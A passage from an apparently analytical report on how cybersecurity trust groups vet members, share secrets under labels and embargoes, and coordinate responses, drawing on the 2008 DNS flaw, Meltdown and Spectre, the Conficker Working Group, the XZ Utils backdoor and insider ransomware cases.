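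Large groups seem to cope by sharing some information with only some of their members. Members can label a message to show how widely it may be shared, send it to a smaller list, or set up a new group for the victims of one intrusion and close it afterwards. NSP-SEC also has national offshoots, including Brazilian and Japanese ones. Between these circles, people rely on what Kaeo calls a chain of trust, in which a member can trust a stranger because a friend does, though less than the member trusts the friend. Many of the circles also overlap. One of Schmidt's interviewees thought 500 was an optimistic estimate for the whole core community and said the same people turned up on nearly all the closed lists.

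### The costs of a closed circle

Closed groups shut out people who could help them. One young researcher told Schmidt that members had invited him into a private chat channel and then sidelined him when he asked for the source code of a program that criminals used. He got back in by capturing malicious software with a decoy computer and offering the group the code. Later an established researcher mentored him for several months and introduced him to others. Exclusion also slows people's training, since Mathew and Cheshire's respondents rated working with colleagues and trusted peers above degrees and certificates as a way to learn.

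The usual defence of secrecy is that attackers read public lists too. Schmidt's interviewees said it could take three months to understand a sophisticated network of hijacked computers, and its owner could undo that work with one update after learning what the defenders knew. That justifies keeping the defenders' findings secret, but not making the group impossible to find. NSP-SEC posts its entry requirements on a public web page, and national response teams often relay messages for organisations that have no member on the lists. Mathew recommends mentoring, local meetups and money for travel, which would help future candidates more than victims who need help now.

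Proving oneself through work, as the young researcher did, may also be getting harder. SourceForge describes a tool called Vouch that lets trusted contributors to open-source software projects vouch for newcomers. The people running these projects had started looking for more deliberate vetting because of low-quality AI-generated contributions. An applicant to a security group could now have an AI model write an impressive analysis, so personal acquaintance may come to matter even more.

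That would worsen another problem, which is that people tend to vouch for people like themselves. Only about 5 per cent of Schmidt's interviewees from the technical community were women, though the sample was not representative. Schmidt also raises the possibility that the community sees security from a Western point of view, though a European member insisted that its secrecy about attacks had nothing to do with politics. A shared background helps people understand each other quickly in an emergency, but members who trained in the same places and know the same people will probably miss the same things. Mathew suggests mentoring programmes aimed at diversity. A group could also require that one of the people vouching for a candidate come from another country or work for a different kind of employer.

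Companies can also lose knowledge when a member leaves. Even large companies usually have only a few people in these groups, and confidentiality rules stop them from briefing colleagues freely. When one of them changes jobs, the successor needs new vouches and may know little about what the group has learned. Trident's manual recommends more than one administrator for larger groups and a shared wiki for procedures, but a wiki can't replace the friendships between members. INOC-DBA handles turnover better because its phone numbers belong to networks. If an engineer leaves, a colleague can still answer the phone, though the caller may never have met that colleague.

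## How secrets are shared before they leak

After admitting someone, a group still has to decide what to tell them and how far they may pass it on. Security groups around the world use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that a sender puts on a message. A British government security centre created it in 1999, and FIRST took it over in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*.

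Version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels, one with a stricter variant. The last column below uses a hypothetical case in which Hugging Face sent its list of suspicious server names to one person at OpenAI on 13 July 2026.

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell | What the person at OpenAI could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Nobody; in a meeting, it stays with those present | Looked for the names alone, without asking a colleague |
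| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | Had OpenAI's security staff search its records |
| TLP:AMBER | Colleagues and clients who need to know | Also told any outside body that OpenAI's team protects |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partner organisations in the same community, but not in public | Also asked security staff at other AI companies |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Published the list |

The sender can add further restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask first. GREEN is the label most likely to cause a misunderstanding, because it depends on what "community" means. If the sender doesn't define it, recipients should assume the whole cybersecurity community. If an AI company wanted to tell only five competitors about a new way past its model's safeguards, but labeled the information GREEN without defining the community, those competitors would be allowed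 to share it with thousands of people in cybersecurity.

### What makes people obey a label

The protocol contains no penalties or rules on encryption, and FIRST says it is not a formal classification scheme. The labels do not override freedom-of-information laws, so a public body might have to release a message marked AMBER.

People fear losing their reputation and their place in the group if they leak. A sender can also stop sharing with a recipient it believes has leaked. In January 2003, the security firm NGSS cut ties with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's reports of software weaknesses to third parties, including potential competitors. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) mentions this case and another from about the same time, in which a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the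 details to a public mailing list. The threat of exclusion can't deter outsiders who steal information, and it works badly when the sender can't tell which of many recipients leaked it.

Telling fewer people is safer. Under the need-to-know rule, the sender shares information only with people who need it to act on the problem. The Trident User Manual says that membership in a group doesn't by itself establish that need, though some people assume it does. For break-ins that may end up in court, the manual favors a temporary group of victims, so such groups have to be easy to set up.

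This works when the victims can identify each other. In July 2026, a group made up of Hugging Face, Modal, JFrog and OpenAI would have had most of the evidence, but nobody knew until 20 July that those were the four companies to invite.

### The arithmetic of an embargo

An embargo is an agreement to keep a discovered weakness secret until a set date, to allow time for a fix. Suppose each of *n* recipients has a probability *p* of leaking before that date, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep quiet is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the probability of a leak is about 15 per cent with 16 recipients and 55 per cent with 80.

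The risk of a leak also grows with time. If the 1 per cent is a monthly risk, 16 people keeping a secret for five months are as likely to leak it as 80 people keeping it for one. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018), who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, likewise concludes from his experience there that the more parties an embargo involves, the shorter it should be.

Assuming that recipients leak independently is a simplification, and it can overstate or understate the chance of a leak. Recipients who use the same compromised email service might all leak at once. In the extreme case where they leak together or not at all, the chance of a leak is only *p*, however many recipients there are. But people may take less care with a secret once they know that 80 others have it, which would make *p* rise with *n*.

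Adding one more person to a group of *n* raises the chance of a leak by *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 17th recipient adds 0.85 percentage points and the 81st only 0.45, because by then the secret is more likely to have leaked already. But each new person's contribution to the fix usually falls much faster, so the shrinking added risk is no reason to keep adding people. Manion would start with the companies whose products contain the original fault, then add those that build on them. In rare cases he would include large service providers and response teams, who may not write any of the fix but can install it for millions of users or explain it to the public. Leaving out a company that has to write a patch leaves all its customers exposed on the day of publication.

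The real value of *p* seems to be low. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told in confidence. CERT/CC must have missed some leaks, though, particularly any to spies who had no reason to publish what they learned.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as google.com into the numerical address of a computer. When a user looks up a name, the Internet provider's name server asks the server responsible for that name and stores the answer for later users. A forger can try to send a false answer first, but it must carry the question's identification number, which is one of 65,536. A forger who guessed wrong used to have to wait until the stored genuine answer expired before trying again.

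Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker trying to plant a false address in a name server did not have to wait between attempts. The attacker could ask the server for one random name after another, and each request gave a new chance to forge a reply. The false address went in the forged reply's additional records, which the server would also store. Everyone who relied on that server could then end up at a fake bank or a fake Google.

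Kaminsky took the bug to Paul Vixie, an engineer who had helped build up the DNS. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, Vixie told him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone. They called a meeting for 31 March at Microsoft's Redmond campus. US government staff and engineers from companies including Cisco and Microsoft attended, and some boarded their flights without knowing what the bug was.

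They decided to release patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky would withhold the details for about another month, until the Black Hat security conference. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber 2008), CERT's case study of the affair, describes how the team then approached roughly 150 vendors in two rounds. The first message gave no details and only tried to find out who had written their own DNS software, so that CERT could learn who needed the secret before sending it to them. The second contained the technical explanation and the timetable.

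The patch made name servers send each question from a randomly chosen port, a numbered connection point on the machine. A forger now had to guess the port as well, raising the number of combinations from 65,536 to about a billion. The vendors released the patch on 8 July as planned, 14 weeks after the meeting. If all 150 had received the details and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would have been 78 per cent. *p* would have had to be below half a per cent for an even chance of keeping the secret. One kept secret is weak evidence about *p*, but it is consistent with Manion's experience.

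The secret came out 13 days later. Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate in public, but on 21 July Halvar Flake, who ran the security firm Zynamics, posted a close but incomplete guess on his blog. Another firm, Matasano, already knew the answer from conference calls with Kaminsky, and published a post that confirmed the guess and filled in what was missing. Matasano soon withdrew the post, but feed readers had saved copies. The same afternoon, a subscriber to a public mailing list wondered whether Matasano had written the post in advance and was waiting for somebody else to work out the flaw (natron, 2008, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*).

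A ready-made attack program was public by 23 July, and CERT had confirmation of real attacks by 30 July. Of one set of servers that Faber tracked, 62 per cent were vulnerable at the start and a quarter still were after a month. On that trend, about half would have been vulnerable when Matasano's post appeared. Faber concludes that the long silence before the patch added very little risk, that a month between the patch and the details would have been enough, and that the early disclosure let attackers in before patching was finished. CERT was judging its own work, and calling a month "enough" seems too generous when a quarter of those servers were still unpatched. But the order of events supports Faber's main point. None of the roughly 150 vendors approached is known to have leaked, and Matasano, which did reveal the flaw, was not among the firms that had to write a patch.

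### Meltdown and Spectre

Processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the cache, a small area of fast memory. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws let a malicious program use those traces to work out data it was not allowed to read, such as another user's passwords. The flaws were in the hardware's design and affected almost every modern computer.

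Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, reported the problem to three chip companies in June 2017. It normally publishes after 90 days. This time it agreed to wait until 9 January 2018, as Intel (2018) explained in a letter to the House of Representatives. The news spread in stages:

| Who | When they learned |
| --- | --- |
| Intel, AMD and Arm | June 2017, from Google |
| Companies that design their own chips on Arm's architecture | Within 10 days of Arm |
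| Selected Intel customers, including computer makers and cloud providers | Once fixes were far enough along |
| Huawei | Some time before publication |
| Companies that manufacture Arm's finished designs | January 2018 |
| US-CERT, the US government's response team, and CERT/CC | 3 January 2018, from the public announcement |

Intel's customers had to agree to keep the information confidential until 9 January. Those customers included the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Some people who had to fix software also felt left out. All About Circuits reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, complained publicly about how the companies had handled the disclosure.

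Signs of the secret began appearing in November. Linux developers work in the open, so anyone could read their changes. One observer, relayed by Willison (2018), thought a change to Linux's memory management looked like a security patch being rushed to meet a deadline. Researchers at Graz University of Technology had also found one of the flaws independently. They completed a working attack on 3 December and emailed Intel at once, but one of them, Michael Schwarz, waited nine days for a reply, according to Changelog's *Keeping Spectre Secret*. The leak formula has no term for the risk that outsiders like the Graz team will find the same flaw. That risk grows with the length of the embargo, even if every recipient keeps the secret.

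On 3 January, with reports circulating in the press, Google published six days early. Many organisations then had to work out within hours what the flaws were and whether they were at risk. Some of the first fixes caused new problems. Intel's update made computers unstable. One Microsoft update stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting, and another, for Windows 7, let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion blames these problems partly on the lack of warning and partly on how hard the flaws were to fix, so a longer embargo might not have prevented them.

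Intel said it had not told the government because telling more people would have made a leak more likely without producing a fix any sooner, and because it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. The first reason holds if the only purpose of telling someone is to get a patch written. Manion replied that response teams can also prepare accurate advice for when the news breaks. He knew of no leak by the Department of Homeland Security's teams. Manion had a stake in the question, since the companies had bypassed the body he worked for, but the confusion of early January supports his view.

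Intel's second reason shows how easily a leak can pre-empt last-minute notice. Under one programme, Microsoft told selected governments about weaknesses five days before planned publication, so a leak six days early would have come a day before the notice.

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 11 July 2018, after its leaders had written to 12 organisations. Intel declined to testify. The committee's chairman, John Thune, reported that only IBM had contacted the US government before the announcement and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help coordinate, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). He also confirmed that Huawei had known early. The committee didn't show that the Chinese government had learned of the flaws this way, and Thune allowed that telling Huawei might have been necessary, presumably because it also had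 products to fix.

Manion told the senators that the delay in informing Homeland Security was "probably too long". Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring government suppliers to give prompt notice, while Thune hoped to avoid a law, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Several companies had already begun giving earlier notice, telling the government about new variants that spring more than a month ahead. Arm flew its chief architect from Cambridge to Washington to brief officials before one of the flaws became public, according to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018).

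Including the government is harder when companies sell to many governments. Manion asked which ones to tell, and suggested that national response teams might agree on common embargo rules. CERT/CC already shared some cases with its counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. Manion also acknowledged that vendors might hold back if governments were involved.

### When rivals gain by sharing

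Intel and AMD are competitors, yet they cooperated on Meltdown and Spectre. Economists have asked when such cooperation makes sense for a company that cares only about its own profit.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms. Each chooses how much to spend on security so as to minimise that spending plus its expected loss from a break-in. If a firm shares a fraction θ of what it learns, its partner benefits as though it had spent some extra money itself. In the simplest version, a shared dollar works exactly as well as one's own. Suppose each firm would spend 100 if it were alone, and that a firm which shares passes on half:

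| | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither shares | 100 | 100 |
| Both share half | 67 | 67 |
| Only Firm 2 shares half | 50 | 100 |

Both firms are equally secure in all three rows, so sharing saves each a third of its costs. But Firm 1 saves even more by taking Firm 2's information and giving nothing back. Firm 2 must then pay for all its own security again, which gives Firm 1 more to borrow. Once Firm 1 stops sharing, Firm 2 gains nothing by continuing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that sharing lowers both firms' costs if somebody can enforce it, but that neither firm shares anything when it is voluntary. In more general versions of the model, sharing can even make security worse because the firms cut their own spending too far, although their total costs still fall.

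One proposed remedy for free-riding is to charge each member for the others' losses, but someone would have to audit those losses. Closed groups have a simpler remedy, which is to expel free-riders. The model leaves this out because its firms choose only once, whereas members of a trust network deal with each other for years. The model also assumes that a firm's profits don't depend on whether its rival suffers a break-in. If customers would switch from the victim to its competitor, firms have more reason to stay silent than the table suggests.

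Gal-Or and Ghose include those customers in their model. Two firms sell similar products, choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing can hurt a firm, since news of its break-ins may get out and frighten buyers. It also makes customers more confident in the rival, but the rival responds to stronger demand by raising its prices, which lets the first firm raise its own. Firms gain more from this weaker price competition when their products are more similar, so Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more in more competitive industries. Larger firms also gain more from sharing. In this model, sharing and security spending rise together, whereas in the other model sharing leads firms to spend less.

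The result depends on customers valuing a firm more when its rivals share with it. If sharing by one firm lowers demand for the other, neither shares anything. Customers also pay for part of the gain through higher prices. In closed groups, customers can't reward sharing because they never hear about it. They might notice that a company belongs to an industry body, but not that one of its engineers warned a competitor.

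The two models give opposite predictions for AI companies, because their products are close substitutes. Both models are algebraic and use no data from real firms. The chip companies had a simpler motive that neither model includes. Google had found the flaws and was going to publish them, so no chipmaker could protect itself by keeping quiet, and each needed the others' help to have a fix ready by the publication date.

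## How a volunteer group acts together: the Conficker worm

Responding to the Conficker worm required more than keeping an embargo, which mostly means staying quiet. People at competing companies and in more than a hundred countries had to work on it daily for months, and none of them could give the others orders.

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it used. Many people had not installed the patch, and at its peak the worm probably infected more than five million computers. It mostly spread and waited for instructions. The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one owner, and nobody knew what the owner wanted. Researchers still don't know whether the worm had one author or several.

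The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the consultancy finished in June 2010 with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. It draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group that fought the worm. The working group's chair called the review independent in a note archived online in Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, but the same note thanks two of the interviewees for helping to get the project funded. The interviewees also checked the draft. The review probably flatters the working group a little, although several interviewees insisted that it include the failures.

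### Orders from a changing list of names

The owners of older botnets left instructions at a few dozen fixed addresses, which defenders learned to shut down. Conficker contained a formula that produced a new list of 250 domain names every day. Each infected machine ran the formula, tried the names and downloaded any instructions it found. The author could run the same formula, register one of the names and leave instructions there. The first version, A, used names under five top-level domains (endings such as .com and .org). Version B, released in late December, used eight, including China's .cn.

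Researchers took the worm apart and recovered the formula, so they could work out future lists too. If they registered a name first, the worm's author could not use it. They pointed these names at a sinkhole, a server that records the address of every machine that contacts it. This let them count infected machines, but they could not tell those machines to remove the worm, because it accepted only code that carried its author's digital signature.

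This method was weak because the defenders had to take every name on every list, while the worm's author needed only one. The security firm FireEye had tried the same thing in late 2008 against a botnet called Srizbi. After about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and the botnet's operators regained control of the infected machines.

### From one company's bill to a working group

*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that by January 2009 another security firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 Conficker domain names a day at its own expense. Versions A and B each had a list of 250, which would explain the 500. Piscitello worked for ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the Internet's naming system. A few other companies helped with the fees, but one person still bore most of the burden. On 28 January a researcher at the firm asked ICANN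 for financial relief.

On the same day, the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks botnets, set up a mailing list for people fighting the worm. Nearly all the first members knew each other. Around then, T.J. Campana of Microsoft contacted Rodney Joffe at Neustar, the company that ran .biz, and Joffe asked ICANN to waive its registration fees. ICANN agreed, though it had never received such a request before.

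As in Estonia, an unrelated conference helped. At the start of February, ICANN held a meeting in Atlanta on the security of the naming system. The three companies that ran version A's five domain endings were there, along with Microsoft, an FBI agent, and ICANN's senior managers and top lawyer. Paul Vixie, who had helped organise the secret DNS repair a year earlier, was there too. They agreed that researchers would produce the daily lists and that the registries, which run the top-level domains, would block the names. A registry can refuse to sell a name, so no one had to buy the names. Many members later called this meeting the real start of the Conficker Working Group.

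Containing version B also required China's help. The members prepared their request carefully and worried about the answer, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday ended. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that China took over domain names that already had owners, without checking them first. China kept its own sinkhole data, and attempts by China and the United States to exchange data caused friction. The rest of the group stored its data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which competing companies accepted as neutral.

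When Microsoft announced the partnership on 12 February, the group had secured every Conficker domain name for the next ten days. Microsoft also offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author, which got far more attention.

### Fifty thousand names a day

The worm's author soon responded with version C, which Microsoft called D. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across at least 110 top-level domains. Most of the newly added top-level domains belonged to individual countries. The Rendon Group says the members had less than three weeks to organise. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates the discovery to 4 March, which gives them four weeks. A detailed analysis was out by 8 March. The shorter figure may count only from when the group had a plan.

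ICANN's staff contacted the national registries using the addresses they had, some of which were out of date. They sent each registry a list of its names and a briefing that members called a "go pack". Some registries wanted to check their own laws, and some would not act without a court order. One accused ICANN of threatening it. Most agreed to help.

The mailing list grew to at least 300 people by late March, about the size that phage had reached in 1988. It had become too big to make decisions, and some members suspected that the worm's author was reading it. In mid-March the group split into smaller lists for analysing the worm, blocking names, managing the sinkhole data and handling the press. A core of about a dozen people made the main decisions. The split allowed a new round of vetting, but even some leaders lost track of what the other sub-groups were doing.

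The task was less hopeless than the number 50,000 suggests, because no machine tried every name. Symantec found that each one picked its own random 500 and tried them once a day. If the defenders missed one name in 10,000, they would leave 50,000 × 0.0001 = 5 names open every day. Only 500/50,000, or 1 per cent, of the machines would try any given open name. Roughly a million machines had version C by April, so one open name would have given the author about 10,000 of them that day.

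The table compares the versions at the same failure rate. It assumes that misses are independent and that every machine is online.

| | Version A or B | Version C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names generated each day | 250 | 50,000 |
| Names each machine tries | 250 | 500 |
| Names left open | One every 40 days | 5 a day |
| Machines that one open name reaches | All | 1% |
| Chance that a given machine finds an open name on a given day | 2.5% | 4.9% |

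The defenders' list became 200 times longer with version C, but the risk to each machine only doubled, because it depends on how many names the machine tries. A single slip was more dangerous on the day it happened with version A or B, while the danger with version C came from small failures that continued. Five names left open each day would reach about 78 per cent of the machines within a month.

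A registry's refusal to block names mattered much more than names missed by mistake. If the names were spread evenly over 110 top-level domains, one registry that did nothing would leave about 450 names open each day. By registering them all, the worm's author could reach 99 per cent of version C's machines in a day. The Rendon Group reports that the volunteers blocked every name on 1 April. This is hard to reconcile with Piscitello's account, which says that certain registries insisted on court orders and that his colleagues doubted they would get everyone on board in time. The last holdouts may have given way, or the Rendon Group's claim may be too strong.

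Nothing happened on 1 April, although some reporters had predicted a catastrophe. About a week later, the worm's author updated the machines infected with version C without using a domain name. Version C could also pass files directly between infected machines, and the author used this to install a program that sent spam and another that sold fake anti-virus software. Some members had suspected all along that the 50,000 domain names were a decoy to keep them busy.

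### What the members said afterwards

Nearly all the interviewees thought the group had achieved its main goal of keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet. This seems mostly right for versions A and B, which had infected far more machines than C. But nearly a million machines moved from the older versions to C despite the group's work. Some moved on 5 March, and more on 10 and 17 March, after members failed to register domain names that should have been on their lists. The review counts two missed names in one place and three in another. The worm's author may also have been able to do more but chosen not to, either because of the publicity or because renting out the machines was profitable enough.

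The members had mixed feelings about having no formal organisation. Deciding by consensus reassured companies that a competitor could not overrule them. But nobody could assign jobs because, as one member put it, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything". Many worked nights and weekends and had no time to check the lists twice. When asked what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, members most often said to prepare for a longer fight. They never began one difficult analysis, which would have taken at least six months, because they didn't expect the group to last that long. Another member thought a criminal botnet called Zeus had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker.

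Rivalry in the group mostly led to arguments about credit. After a news article in early February named two companies that planned to block the domains, others complained that the two were taking credit for everyone's work. The leaders asked members not to talk to reporters, while some members were briefing paying clients and governments. Companies also worried that rivals would use the sinkhole data to sell clean-up services to the victims.

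The group unintentionally left out useful people. In early February, members shared an analysis of the worm by SRI International, a research institute, but nobody from SRI belonged to the group yet. Another researcher, who joined more than a month late, said nobody had invited them. Piscitello doubts that anyone in the response knew everyone else or could say who had received which information.

The US government heard about Conficker informally, from several researchers who separately told people they knew at the FBI, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. US-CERT, the government's own response team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, about six weeks after the list began. One interviewee thought the informal warnings had worked, but different agencies may have learned different things at different times. Most members who discussed this said information flowed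 only towards the government. Some were annoyed to find their research copied word for word into classified briefings without credit. Copying without credit is also a security problem, because an analyst who sees the same finding in two reports may think two teams have confirmed it.

### The machines nobody cleaned

Blocking the domain names kept versions A and B from contacting their author, but the worm stayed on the machines. In October 2009 about seven million computers were still infected. Interviewees who saw cleaning them as one of the group's goals called the result an "absolute failure" or something close to it. The group had no list of the owners, and the Internet providers that could identify them had little reason to spend money doing so.

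Several countries later set up national campaigns in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped remove them. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tested whether these campaigns sped up the removal of Conficker. They had the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 and used data for 62 countries. Many providers often change their customers' IP addresses, so one machine can look like several over a week. The researchers therefore took the average number of different addresses seen per hour and divided it by the number of broadband subscribers.

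For each country, the study fitted a curve that rises to a peak and then falls by a constant percentage each week. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 0.9 per cent a week, or 37 per cent a year, so it took about a year and a half to halve. Countries with a campaign, including Germany, Japan and Australia, did no better than the others. A statistical test comparing the two groups gave *p* = 0.54, meaning that if the campaigns had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about half the time.

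Only six or seven of the countries had campaigns, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. It also compares countries with each other rather than each country before and after its campaign, and staff at the German centre said that much of the country's Conficker work was over before it opened in 2010. Still, a large effect should have been visible. Providers may have ignored Conficker because the working group had already made it fairly harmless. That would have been a mistake, since about 15 per cent of the addresses infected with a newer and more dangerous botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's logs. (The overlap was 6 per cent when the researchers compared the logs day by day, which is probably the safer figure.)

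A country's wealth and its computer users' habits mattered more. After Asghari and colleagues accounted for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, countries' levels of computer development and software piracy explained 78 per cent of the variation in peak infections. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims seem to have been people who rarely replaced their computers. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. After six years, nearly a million machines still had Conficker.

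### Four thousand volunteers and a blocklist

The Conficker group grew because it needed particular people, such as whoever ran Belize's domain names, whereas the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition tried letting everybody in. Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos founded the coalition on 19 March 2020 in the chat program Slack, to fight criminals exploiting the pandemic. After three months, more than 4,000 people had joined. The coalition published a free blocklist, a list of malicious domain names that anyone could use to protect a network.

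Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, joined the coalition openly as researchers and followed its list until July, by which time 46,832 names had appeared on it. The coalition had accepted 738 people into the group through which members submitted names, but only 47 submitted any, and ten of them supplied 90 per cent of the group's submissions. The group contributed just 1.2 per cent of the names on the list, far fewer than security companies did.

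The coalition had to check the submissions, since a false entry could block an innocent website. Volunteers first did this by hand. In April the coalition automated the checks with VirusTotal, a service that shows whether dozens of security scanners have flagged a website. A website's name went onto the list if ten scanners had already flagged it, which kept out most mistakes but also most new names. Only about 5 per cent of the names members submitted passed. The list filled up with ordinary fraud, and more of its names contained "whatsapp" than contained any word connected with the pandemic.

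To see how much the list added, Bouwman and colleagues checked whether a registry, a domain seller or Google's browser warnings had acted against each name before the coalition listed it. At least one had done so for 58.4 per cent of all the names, but for only 25.1 per cent of those related to COVID-19. The coalition therefore did best at the job it was founded to do, though this amounts to only about 920 names. The check covered only those three defences, and at least ten scanners had already flagged most of the names, so the list mainly spread existing knowledge to people who didn't have it.

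The coalition said in May that more than 60,000 Internet addresses had been fetching the list. Quad9, a free service that looks up domain names and blocks dangerous ones, began using it that month. Quad9 had at one point blocked only 30 per cent of the listed names, but after adopting the list it blocked almost all of them. It is harder to say how many attacks this stopped. When the researchers visited 250 newly listed sites within four hours of listing, 71 per cent were already unavailable.

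Activity on Slack peaked about a week and a half after the launch. A tool that let ordinary members help check names became available in June, after most of them had stopped participating.

### What goodwill could not supply

The volunteers who fought Conficker were very good at work that was urgent, needed rare skills and lay within their own or their employers' power. They analyzed version C of the worm within days, and registry staff blocked domain names on systems they already ran. They also persuaded strangers in other countries to help, which a government might have found harder. Several interviewees thought the international cooperation would have become political if the US government had led it. Most of the volunteers had backing, however. They used company equipment, and the US government funded SRI's research.

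The group needed dedicated staff for its routine work. Interviewees suggested two or three paid staff, and never more than five, to check the daily lists, keep track of tasks and record what happened. One member said that any task lasting more than a few days got lost. Some interviewees thought mistakes would have occurred even with paid staff, but the missed names in March were the kind of error that a second person with a checklist can catch. The 2020 coalition had the same trouble with checking, even though it had 4,000 members.

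Other tasks needed legal authority. A registry that required a court order could not act on a request from the mailing list, and even a day's delay was serious because the domain names changed daily. Members could not arrest anyone or lawfully enter strangers' computers to remove the worm. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with the fake anti-virus business. If criminals ran a stolen AI model on rented machines in a dozen countries, contacts at the cloud companies might shut down some of them the same night, but the group would probably need police and courts for the rest.

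The group's authority to block names depended partly on goodwill. ICANN had set aside its own contract terms because the people in Atlanta trusted each other. The group took some legitimate websites offline by mistake, though it restored them quickly, and no regulator was watching. One security expert warned Piscitello that people get some leeway the first time they break the rules and much less the second time. ICANN has since created a procedure for the registries of endings such as .com to request a waiver in an emergency. Piscitello wanted more of these formal arrangements to supplement the volunteers, since some people would not or could not take part in an official body.

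## Infiltration, state pressure and expulsion

The Conficker volunteers vetted people again when they split their mailing list, but vetting fails if a member is an impostor or later turns to crime. It also can't protect a secret that a member's government can legally demand. Sometimes the law requires a group to expel a member whom the others still trust.

### The helpful stranger

XZ Utils is free file-compression software that many versions of Linux depend on. Its founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it as a volunteer. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes more than two years of diligent and useful work, during which Tan became a maintainer. This let Tan add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In early 2024, Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into other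 people's computers, to two releases.

Tan may have had help. *XZ Backdoor*, a timeline on a personal blog, says that in spring 2022 other accounts complained that Collin had lost interest, and pressed him to promote Tan. Collin replied that poor health limited what he could do and that he valued Tan's contributions. The blog calls these accounts fake, but BTW Media points out that the public records don't prove that one person or organisation ran them all. The records also don't establish who Tan was.

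Andres Freund found the backdoor by accident while investigating why a login program had become slow. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes that he was a database developer, not a security analyst. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, 29 months after Tan's first contribution. In a message that TechTarget quoted, Freund noted that few Linux distributions had adopted the backdoored releases by then, and that most of those had done so only in test versions.

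Collin could have honestly vouched for Tan's skill and reliability, but not for Tan's identity, since as far as the public record shows they knew each other only through messages and code. A group that admits people on the strength of their work would have let Tan in, while one that required two members to have met the candidate, or to have worked with them at a real employer, would probably have turned Tan away. Meeting someone doesn't prove who they are, though, because an intelligence service patient enough to spend two years on compression software could also send someone to conferences under a false name.

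One impostor also makes the next one easier to admit. Suppose a group requires two vouches. The first impostor has to fool two members, but the second has to fool only one, because the first impostor supplies the other vouch. After that, the pair can vouch for any number of accomplices unless somebody objects. In its ethics code, FIRST tells teams to assume trust at first and to extend it to teams that other teams trust. This helps in an emergency, when there is no time for introductions, but it also lets trust in an impostor spread from team to team. A group could refuse to count vouches from anyone who joined in the past year, but that rule would not have stopped Tan, who was around for longer than that.

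### Responders who joined the attackers

Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked for DigitalMint, negotiating for companies hit by ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Between April and December 2023, the three carried out ransomware attacks of their own, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. They used software from the BlackCat gang, which took 20 per cent of any ransom. Information Age reports that one victim, a medical device company in Florida, paid them about $1.2 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), Martino also told the gang how much insurance some victims had so that it could demand more from them.

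All three pleaded guilty. A federal judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years in prison each on 1 May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Goldberg had fled abroad, and the FBI followed him through ten countries, according to an earlier department release. Martino has since received a prison sentence too. The authorities seized $10 million of his assets, and the court scheduled a hearing for 17 September to set restitution for the victims. Prosecutors did not accuse either employer of involvement.

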